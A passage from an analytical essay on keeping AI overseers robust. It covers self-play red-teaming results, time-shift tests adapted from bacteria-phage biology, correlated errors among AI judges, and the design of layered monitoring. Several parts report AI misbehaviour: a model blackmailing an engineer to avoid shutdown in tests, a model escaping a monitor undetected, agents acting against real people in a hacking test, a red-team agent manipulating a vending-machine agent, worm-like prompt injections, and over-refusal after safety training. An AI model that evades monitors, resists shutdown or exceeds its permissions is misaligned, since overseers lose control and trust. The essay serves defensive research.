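| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Self-play gave the defender its largest advantage on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the team's starting requests. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks collected elsewhere, self-play was no better than fixed prompts. The advantage was also less consistent for smaller models. Part of the advantage may come from the new prompts that self-play generated, which increased the number of training examples by 50%.

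Training weakened some ordinary abilities, but mostly not because of self-play. General knowledge did not change, while the ability to follow exact instructions fell by about six percentage points under both kinds of training. The self-play model's score on a test of conversational quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0 when training left out the ordinary conversations, but rose slightly to 38.1 when it included them. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, however, the score fell from 24.7 to 21.4 even with the conversations.

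Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defender was still vulnerable to attackers that could plan. One automated attacker that spreads a request over several messages succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful requests before self-play and on 66% afterwards.

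Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but it means the developer deploys a model that has practised writing attacks. The developer should therefore check whether the model will write them for users. OpenAI avoided this problem by keeping GPT-Red separate from the models it sells.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, also uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then updates the attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time. A stronger AI model grades both. The defender earns its reward for resisting harmful requests and for giving useful answers to harmless ones.

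| Defender (Qwen2.5-7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 73.5% |
| Trained with a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 73.4% |
| Trained with a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 73.3% |

The first four columns of results are attack success rates. The larger attacker produced the more robust defender, and general knowledge barely changed. But that defender answered only 88.8% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.2%, so some of its safety came from refusing too much.

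Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare AdvGRPO with training on fixed attacks, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from letting both sides adapt. They report lower attack success rates for AdvGRPO than for Self-RedTeam on the same base model, but they took the Self-RedTeam figures from another paper. One of those figures, for WildJailbreak, differs from what Liu and colleagues report (41.1% versus 48.9%), which makes small differences between the systems hard to interpret.

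Giving the attacker early training mattered. When both models began without special training, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. In shorter test runs, removing the attacker's early training raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, although the results varied widely between the three repetitions.

AdvGRPO's main weakness was that its attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. The team tried two techniques for keeping it varied. One helped slightly but was difficult to adjust, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. The attacker's lack of variety may explain why the defender still failed on 24% of the DAN attacks. The two sides' rewards levelled off after around 500 steps, but the defender may have learned to resist only the few approaches that its attacker still used, so a developer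 shouldn't treat stable rewards as proof of equilibrium.

### Whether better attackers keep producing safer models

OpenAI describes automated red-teaming as a form of self-improvement for safety, in which today's models help make future ones safer. Wallace and colleagues call it a "flywheel". They expect training against each more robust model to produce a better attacker, which then makes the next model more robust.

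OpenAI's record fits this so far. The company has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, and in the competition scenarios the attack success rate fell with each new model it tested, starting with GPT-5.3. But OpenAI's models also changed in many other ways over those months, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. AdvGRPO's better results with a larger attacker also support one half of the cycle.

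GPT-Red can also find attacks outside the settings it trained in. In the competition scenarios, it found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

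The main objection is that a developer's attacker covers only the kinds of attack it was trained to find. OpenAI set GPT-Red's goals and usually let it change only one tool response or a limited set of files. These rules keep its attacks realistic, but they also determine which attacks it searches for. Wallace and colleagues accept part of the objection, cautioning that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

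A gap in coverage matters more than its size suggests, because attackers can choose their methods. Suppose a red-team agent covers 80% of the known kinds of attack, and training reduces the success rate of those attacks from 30% to 3%. The other 20% still succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate falls to 8.4%, but an attacker who discovers the gap still succeeds 30% of the time.

A later discovery suggests that the coverage can grow. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September GPT-Red was found to have produced injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulations and plans to train future models against them. The flywheel is supposed to work this way, alerting the developer to a danger in time to prepare for it. But the discovery came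 more than two months after OpenAI had presented GPT-5.6 as its most robust model, so strong results on existing tests did not mean that the list of attacks was complete.

Mutual improvement could also slow as defenders get better. In AdvGRPO's training method, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same score. If each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure and the system compares eight at a time, about 6% of groups contain only failures when the success rate is 30%, 72% when it is 4%, and 96% when it is 0.5%. The attacker would then learn little from most of its attempts, just when the remaining weaknesses are hardest to find. Developers can reduce the problem by giving partial credit for near misses and by keeping some weaker defenders in the pool.

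OpenAI supplements self-play with other tests. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes testing by human experts and outside groups, and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests. The company also planned to continue automated red-teaming after release. Testers who did not design the attacker's training are especially useful because they are less likely to share its designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like.

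A developer who trains an overseer through self-play should keep at least one attacker out of training, preferably one built by a different team from a different model. If the overseer resists its training partner 96% of the time but the outside attacker only 70% of the time, the 70% figure is the better guide to what a new attacker could do. After training the overseer on the outside attacker's methods, the developer needs a new outside attacker for the next test.

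## Measuring after deployment whether there is an arms race

Suppose that attackers get past an overseer on half of their attempts in January, July and December. Both sides may have improved, both may have cycled through the same strategies, or neither may have changed. The operator can't tell which from the success rates, because each was measured between attackers and overseers of the same date. To find out, the operator has to test attackers from one date against overseers from another.

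### Three histories with the same success rate

The three tables below show invented attack success rates. Rows are attackers and columns are defenders, both ordered from earliest to latest. A defender may be an overseer or an agent that has to resist attacks itself. Attackers and defenders from the same date meet on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the rate is always 50%.

In an arms race, the other cells change steadily:

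| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Attacker 3 nearly always beats defender 1, and defender 3 nearly always beats attacker 1. Both sides have improved a lot, but at the same rate.

Under fluctuating selection, old methods come back:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
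|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Attacker 1's methods mostly fail against defender 2 but work again against defender 3. Attacker 3 is no better than attacker 1 against anyone.

If neither side changes, every cell is the same:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
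| Attacker 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average success rate at each gap in time is a convenient summary. In the arms race, attackers succeed 90% of the time against defenders two versions older than themselves, and the rate falls by 20 points with each newer version of the defender, to 10% against defenders two versions newer than the attackers. Under fluctuating selection, the averages across the same gaps are 50%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 50%, with no overall slope.

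A change on the diagonal would not show whether there is an arms race either. If attackers' success rate against the overseer of the same date rose from 50% to 60%, they might be winning an arms race, or they might be improving against an overseer that nobody has updated.

The pattern affects what an operator should do with old overseers. Under fluctuating selection, an operator could run defenders 1 and 2 together and let either one block an action. None of the three attackers would then succeed more than 20% of the time, although the operator would have to deal with both defenders' false alarms. In the arms race, adding defenders 1 and 2 to defender 3 might help very little, because attacker 3 beats them even more often than it beats defender 3.

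### Time-shift tests on bacteria and viruses

Biologists call this comparison a time-shift test and use it mostly on organisms that survive freezing, usually bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called bacteriophages or phages. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (Koskella and Parr, 2015) explains that pairs from the same date can show little change over time because each new adaptation on one side cancels one on the other. Thawing an old sample removes this problem because the old phages have had no chance to respond to the bacteria's later adaptations.

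Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, ran a particularly thorough version. They grew 12 populations of one bacterium and one phage, half in a rich nutrient broth and half in a poor one. Every two days for 24 days, they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh broth, and they froze a sample at every second transfer. They later revived 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of the six frozen dates and tested all 120 phages from a population on all 120 of its bacteria, for a total of 14,400 pairings per population.

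In five of the six rich populations, phages infected bacteria from their past more easily than bacteria from their future, as in the arms-race table. Only two of the six poor ones showed this pattern. In three of the poor populations, infectivity and resistance varied from date to date without a lasting trend. The team's explanation is that resistance harms a bacterium more when food is scarce, and that smaller populations meet fewer phages, which makes resistance less useful.

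The same two species can therefore have an arms race in one setting and not in another. By analogy, attackers with little computing power may not behave like those in a well-funded laboratory's training run.

Arms races may also fade. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall et al., 2011) studied the same bacterium and phage and found that the arms races typical of short experiments slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. The paper attributes this to a disadvantage of being a generalist. A phage that can infect many kinds of bacteria, or a bacterium that resists many phages, does worse in other ways, and the disadvantage grows as its range widens. An AI defender may face a similar tradeoff if resisting more kinds of attack makes it refuse more harmless requests. Developers who reduce those refusals could make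 old attacks work again.

Coevolution sometimes stops. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, a review, describes early laboratory studies in which it lasted for between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence. It ended when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to overcome.

The two sides can also follow different patterns, as phages and bacteria do in the leaves of horse chestnut trees. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that the phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier, which suggests fluctuating selection. A researcher who had tested only one earlier date would have missed the drop. The bacteria's resistance looks more like one side of an arms race. When Koskella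 and Parr tested 768 bacteria collected in September against phages from June to September, the bacteria resisted phages from every earlier month better than September's, whichever tree the phages came from.

Koskella and Parr also ruled out the possibility that the early-season samples contained few phages, by testing July's phages on bacteria from both July and September. AI teams need a similar control, since an archived attacker may fail just because some tool it relied on no longer works. Before drawing any conclusion, the team should check that the archived attacker still beats the defender from its own date about as often as it did then.

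### GPT-Red's attackers and defenders

OpenAI's research on GPT-Red, the red-team agent it trained through self-play, includes what amounts to a time-shift test. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and defender at different stages of training, then tested the saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. In each task, the attacker tried to make a model break its developer's instructions. Later attackers nearly always did better against all of the defenders, and early attackers did poorly.

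This result matches the pattern down the columns of the arms-race table. An arms race best explains it, because the defender also became more robust during self-play. Without that second result, it could mean that only the attacker had improved.

However, this arms race took place within a training run, where OpenAI rewarded both sides for improving and updated both throughout. After deployment, either side may go unchanged for months while the other improves. The experiment also covers only one kind of task. And if Hall and colleagues' result has any parallel in AI, a comparison that stops when training ends could miss a later shift to fluctuating selection.

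Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on models it had not trained against. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This resembles testing a single attacker against successive defenders, but a stored attack can't adjust to a new defender as a live attacker can, so replays may make new defenders look safer than they are.

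Most evidence from outside training also fills in only part of a table. The AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor is closer to a column, because it compares successive models under similar monitoring. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of the figures. In the weakest of the institute's simulated test environments, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The rate for the newest model tested was 32%, so the rise was not steady.

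Those numbers are a good reason to improve monitors, but they only cover changes in the models being monitored. To look for an arms race, testers would also have to try the same models against successive monitors. Apollo's exercise with Anthropic's auto-mode classifier did part of this by testing an old and a new overseer on the same attacks, but it did not include a series of improving attackers.

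### Fixed standards and how they drift

Myxomatosis researchers could not freeze a rabbit and revive it, so Frank Fenner and his successors relied on two fixed standards. One was stored virus of the strain released in 1950. The other was laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species as wild ones but had not been through the epidemics. Testing field viruses on laboratory rabbits showed how the virus had changed, and testing stored virus on wild rabbits showed how the rabbits had changed. Together with same-date tests, they give a rough two-by-two table, which can be filled in from the 2022 account by Kerr and colleagues:

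| | Laboratory rabbits | Wild rabbits in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Virus released in 1950 | 99.8% die | Most recover |
| Viruses from the 1990s | Nearly all die, in tests of a 1993 virus | About half die, or fewer |

At least some of the later viruses were still extremely severe in laboratory rabbits, so the survival of wild rabbits must owe a lot to resistance. Same-date pairs alone could suggest that the virus had become mild, because deaths in those pairs fell from 99.8% to about half. But the laboratory rabbits can't show whether the 1993 virus was any deadlier than the original, because both kill nearly all of them. Testing attackers against a fixed standard reveals little about which is better if all of them beat it or none do.

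Kerr and colleagues warn against comparing modern grades of virulence with old ones, partly because of an experiment with antibacterial drugs. The 1993 virus killed untreated laboratory rabbits in 11.7 days on average, but those given the drugs lasted 16.1 days. The same kind of treatment made no difference with the original virus. Two viruses with the same grade may therefore be dangerous for different reasons.

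The rabbits used as the standard also changed. Fenner and a colleague noticed in 1965 that the original virus took 12.5 days to kill a newly adopted breed, compared with 10.8 days for the previous one. After the more recent change of supplier, one virus killed five of six rabbits from the old supplier and none of six from the new one. Results also vary by chance in groups this small. Another virus took an average of 19.1 days to kill rabbits from the new supplier in one trial and 11.8 days in the next, enough to move it from grade 3A to grade 1.

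AI tests can drift in the same ways. A new agent may score well on an old test because it recognises the test, so its score would not be comparable with its predecessor's. When a vendor updates the AI judge that grades the results, the effect is like changing the rabbit supplier. The remedy is to run the old and new standards side by side before switching. Kerr and colleagues made this comparison only after the new rabbits had proved partly resistant, when they obtained the old line again and infected both lines with the same eight viruses.

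### Why a measure used in training needs an independent check

A fixed test also loses its value if developers train on it or on very similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this at Anthropic, using a test that put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

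The team then trained the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. About 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But separate automated audits, covering a wider range of misbehaviour, found no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

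Training the model instead to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own produced nearly the same score on the original test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. This model also did better on an automated audit, which showed a difference in behavior that the original test had missed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

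These experiments concern a model's alignment, not an overseer's accuracy, but the same problem should arise whenever a developer trains either one on the measure used to judge it. The check has to be a different kind of test, because new examples of a familiar one would have missed the problem here. It also has to be kept out of training. Even an audit covers a limited set of situations, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, and it would become less informative if developers started using its scores to choose between models.

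It helps if the people who run the check do not train either side. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that such evaluators test specific claims about a developer's monitors, including claims that the monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent running without authorisation.

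### A measurement routine

An operator can combine these methods into a routine to repeat at every major release, or every quarter if attackers change faster than that:

1. Archive each version of the overseer together with its prompts, alert thresholds, exemptions and AI judge. Archive the targets too. The operator usually can't obtain an outside attacker's AI, but can keep records of its attacks and save dated copies of a red-team agent as a stand-in.
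2. Test the newest overseer against every archived attacker, and the newest attacker against every archived overseer. If there are already four versions of each, adding a fifth takes nine new comparisons, and the other 16 can stay as they are.
3. Keep a set of withheld tests that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. Replace it if it leaks, after running the old and new sets together once.
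4. Plant known cases of misbehaviour in live traffic at a steady rate, in a form that can do no damage, and record how many the overseer catches and how many lead to the right response.

With 100 attempts per cell, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is precise enough to recognise the arms-race table. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from 4% takes about 1,100 attempts per cell. Low rates are still worth measuring because they can change by a large factor. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, the chance of infection rose thirtyfold, from 0.05% for phages from day 4 of an experiment to 1.5% for those from day 12.

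Planted cases help explain a change in the number of alarms. If alarms fall while the overseer still catches 95% of planted cases, its targets are probably behaving better, at least in the ways that the planted cases imitate. If it now catches only 80%, some of the drop in alarms comes from misses. But AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers had generated them. An operator should therefore use several methods to make the cases and keep part of the mix the same from one quarter to the next, so that a change in the catch rate reflects a change in the overseer rather than in the cases.

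| Sign | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New attackers do better against the current overseer and all the old ones | Attackers are improving faster than the overseer | Update the overseer soon, and limit retries and permissions until then |
| New attackers do better against all the old overseers, but no better against the current one | An arms race that is roughly level | Keep up the pace of updates, and do not go back to an old version |
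| Old attacks start working again | Fluctuating selection, or an update that undid a fix | Put archived attacks back into training, and consider running an old overseer alongside the new one |
| Scores improve on tests used in training but not on withheld tests | The overseer has learned the tests | Base decisions on the withheld tests |
| The overseer catches fewer planted cases, although nobody has updated it | New exemptions, a looser threshold or a change in the traffic | Review the settings and what the overseer can see |

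The operator should act on the pattern in the table, but should also set a limit on the attackers' success rate and decide, before seeing the results, what will happen if they exceed it. An arms race in which attackers succeed 2% of the time does less damage than a standstill in which they succeed 20% of the time, if the attacks are equally common and equally harmful. For example, an overseer that guards a payment system might lose its power to approve transfers on its own if it misses more than 3% of planted cases in a month. With 200 planted cases, that means at least seven misses. An overseer whose true miss rate is 2% would reach seven about one month in nine by chance, so the operator should either plant more cases or accept an occasional unnecessary restriction.

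## Putting together a system in which AI oversees AI

Regular measurement shows an operator when an overseer is failing, but how much harm follows depends on the rest of the system. The table lists six choices the system's designer has to make, with a reasonable default for each and the kind of support behind it.

| Choice | Reasonable default | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Whether verdicts feed training | Keep at least one overseer's verdicts out | Experiments on AI models |
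| Whether overseers come from different model families | Choose pairs by how much their errors overlap | Experiments on AI models |
| Whether to hold some overseers in reserve | Keep one, and test it regularly | Analogy |
| Graded or all-or-nothing responses | Graded, with an immediate block for actions nobody can undo | Analogy and arithmetic |
| Permissions and recall | Reversible actions only, and a rehearsed way to withdraw the overseer | Incidents with AI agents, and analogy |
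| Where people review | Irreversible actions, dismissed alerts and a sample of agreed verdicts | Experiments on AI models and people |

### Whether verdicts feed training

Pests become resistant to a natural enemy only if that enemy affects which of them breed. Similarly, an overseer's verdicts cannot train a model to hide misbehaviour if they never affect its training.

The AI evidence mostly concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Monitors can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile.

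In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. They then rewarded each model for reasoning that was informative about its own output, without using any monitor's verdicts. All three became easier to monitor. Some of the damage can therefore be reversed, but a developer has to notice it first.

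Keeping verdicts out of training gives up an easy way to show a model what it did wrong. A more basic objection, which the industry group Frontier Model Forum accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), is that supervising a model's reasoning during training may turn out to be right even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. That would be true if the training removed far more misbehaviour than it hid.

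A developer can check whether a model is learning to evade its overseer by training it on one overseer's verdicts and withholding another's. If the first overseer's alarms fall from 100 a week to 20 while the second's fall only from 100 to 80, much of the apparent improvement is probably evasion. But if the two overseers have the same blind spots, both counts will fall and the developer won't be able to tell evasion from real improvement.

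### Whether overseers come from different model families

A pest with several natural enemies should find it harder to escape them all. The equivalent in AI is to use overseers from different model families, usually from different developers, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models make more similar mistakes as they become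 more capable.

Adding more judges does little to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences, but differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

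Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether mixing families helps, using 15 models from five families. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p* and *q* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a share

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more from measuring a particular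 pair than from checking who made the models.

Other kinds of variety have also left judges with shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make judges' errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

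Related models may also favour each other. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect when a model reviews an action it has just taken. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve code written after a prompt injection if it had just written that code itself. In another, a model rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time when it reviewed the code in a fresh conversation, compared with 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

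Starting a fresh conversation for each review is therefore an easy precaution, even when the overseer and its target are the same model. Belonging to the same model family doesn't always cause favouritism. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge from the same family as the model it was reading scored 0.605 on one test, compared with 0.615 for a judge from another family.

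Two overseers with the same blind spot resemble the two clonal wasps in the model of New Zealand's stem weevil, where the second wasp added almost nothing. The wasps' main problem was that they could not adapt, but developers can retrain both overseers once they find the blind spot. The analogy therefore supports updating overseers frequently at least as strongly as it supports using different kinds.

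Using a second model family may also require the operator to send private logs to another company, maintain another system and accept a weaker model. Kohli's results suggest that the money might be better spent on the best single overseer. This is a serious objection, but an operator needs labelled cases from its own work to know which overseer is best. The same cases would show whether a second overseer catches anything the first one misses.

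### What a second layer adds

Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. The first overseer catches 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, producing 95 true alerts and 999 false ones. A second overseer reviews these alerts and confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, leaving about 86 true alerts and 50 false ones. The share of alerts that are true rises from 9% to 63%.

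This assumes that whatever misled the first overseer doesn't mislead the second. If the second overseer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain and only 15% of alerts are real.

Under Gorbett and colleagues' formula, a correlation of only 0.21 is enough to produce this result when the false-alarm rates are 1% and 5%. The table also gives results for the two correlations they measured, within and across model families. Those measurements come from factual claims, on which the models made many more errors, so they may not apply to monitoring.

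| Correlation between false alarms | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 267 | 24% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 613 | 12% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 830 | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.36, the second overseer is nearly worthless, because 9% of the first overseer's alerts were already real. It also dismisses nine or ten true alerts, which raises the number of bad sessions that get through from 5 to about 14. It sees only alerts, so it cannot recover the 5 sessions that the first overseer missed.

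The designer could instead have both overseers read every session and let either one raise an alert. If the second catches 90% of all bad sessions and its misses are independent of the first's, the two together miss one bad session in every 200. If their misses have a correlation of 0.26, they miss about 2 in 100. But they also raise between 5,000 and 6,000 false alerts. Requiring confirmation is better for common problems that do little damage, but when a problem is rare and could be disastrous, it is better to let either overseer raise an alert.

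### Whether to hold some overseers in reserve

Pests cannot adapt to an enemy they have never met. Similarly, a developer could keep one overseer out of daily use, so that neither models in training nor outside attackers can adapt to it, and deploy it when the active overseer begins to fail. This idea is inferred from biology. The closest evidence from AI is Anthropic's finding that audits withheld from training exposed misbehaviour that a test used in training no longer detected.

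A reserve overseer may add little protection if it shares the active overseer's weaknesses. Pests that resist one pesticide sometimes resist its replacement, and the research on shared errors suggests that a method that beats the active overseer may also beat the reserve. The developer should therefore test the reserve on archived attacks and newly discovered misses. A small sample of live sessions would reveal little, because a reserve that read 5% of the 100,000 sessions would see, on average, only 0.25 of the five bad sessions that the first overseer missed.

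If the reserve overseer could have caught two of those five sessions, holding it back also lets two more bad sessions through in every batch. If either could cause a disaster, the operator should use both overseers and start building a replacement. A reserve makes more sense where single failures are tolerable and attackers adapt quickly.

### Whether responses are graded

Milder strains of the myxoma virus soon replaced the deadliest one, and an overseer that ends every suspicious session may not last long either. Graded responses let an overseer act on weak evidence with less harm to the people it interrupts.

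In the two-layer example, suppose that ending a session destroys an hour of work and pausing it delays work by two minutes. If the first overseer ends every session it flags, it destroys 999 hours of harmless work. If it only pauses them, and the system ends a session only when the second overseer also flags it, the loss falls to about 83 hours. If the overseers share 500 false alarms, the loss is about 533 hours. The drawback of pausing is that nine or ten bad sessions resume after a short delay.

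Claude Code's auto mode already uses a graded design, but Anthropic has not isolated the effect of the grading, so most of the support for it comes from analogy and arithmetic.

Biology also supplies an argument against graded responses. Bt crops work best when they produce enough toxin to kill insects that carry only one copy of a resistance gene. A lower dose would let these partly resistant insects survive and breed. Similarly, if an overseer warns at one level of suspicion and blocks at another, an attacker can learn how close an attempt came to succeeding and improve it step by step. An operator can reduce this problem by basing the response on how much harm an action could do and by giving outsiders the same uninformative message at every level of suspicion. Graded responses also take more work to design and test than a single rule.

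### What an overseer may do, and how to withdraw it

Queensland could not take back the cane toads it released, and a designer should assume that some of an overseer's actions will be equally hard to reverse. The AI evidence comes from agents that had too much access, though they were being tested and were not overseers. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded to one such case, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a test of hacking skills. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of the paused tests about two months after reporting the incident.

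An overseer with tools is also an agent, so the same controls should apply to it. monika_j and Hobbhahn also want outside evaluators to check whether a developer's monitors are trustworthy. Until outside evaluators have done this, an overseer built from the same model as its target should not have broader permissions than the target.

An overseer that can only notify people may be too slow to stop an automated attack that takes minutes. Giving it temporary powers is a reasonable compromise. For example, it could suspend an account for 30 minutes, after which the suspension lapses unless a person renews it. An attacker could wait for the suspension to lapse, so this works only if somebody is on duty to renew it.

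Staff should rehearse withdrawing the overseer, too. They should know who can switch it off, what takes over its work, and how to reverse its recent actions. They also need a way to notice that it has failed without relying on the overseer itself. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened containment after the summer's incidents but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

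### Where people should review

Harm can go unmeasured for decades if nobody looks for it, as happened with the cane toad. In AI oversight, people often look only at alerts, and the two-layer example suggests where some of their time would be better spent.

If the overseers' false alarms are independent, checking all 136 remaining alerts takes 34 hours at 15 minutes each. Shared errors raise this to about 146 hours. Of the bad sessions that got through, nine or ten are among the roughly 960 alerts that the second overseer dismissed, so a reviewer would find about one in 100. The other five are among the nearly 99,000 sessions that neither overseer flagged, where a reviewer would find about one in 20,000. An hour of reviewing dismissed alerts finds about 200 times as many bad sessions as an hour of reviewing unflagged sessions.

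People should also check cases on which overseers agree. When all nine judges in Kohli's main dataset agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Between 31% and 48% of the top tenth were false, compared with 5–18% of a random sample. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, so an operator would have to train it on their own cases.

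An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, only one of which could be true. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. An operator could similarly ask overseers to judge, in separate runs, the claim that a user authorised a deletion and the claim that the user did not. The check cannot detect cases where both models confidently reverse the truth. On three of the datasets, these cases made up 23–73% of the shared errors in readings of the models' internal states.

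The main objection to relying on people is that they are slow and lose concentration, as Anthropic's testers did. AI can also influence their conclusions. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that the biases of its AI analysts probably affected the investigators' own impressions. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of raw sessions before they see any AI verdict, and should have few enough cases to read each one properly.

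### When the target is more capable than its overseer

All these choices become harder if the target is much more capable than the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to defeat another's oversight. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on users' comparisons of chatbots, and separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game.

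They then estimated the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The table gives the estimates for a final target 400 points above the first overseer, with the number of steps that makes success most likely.

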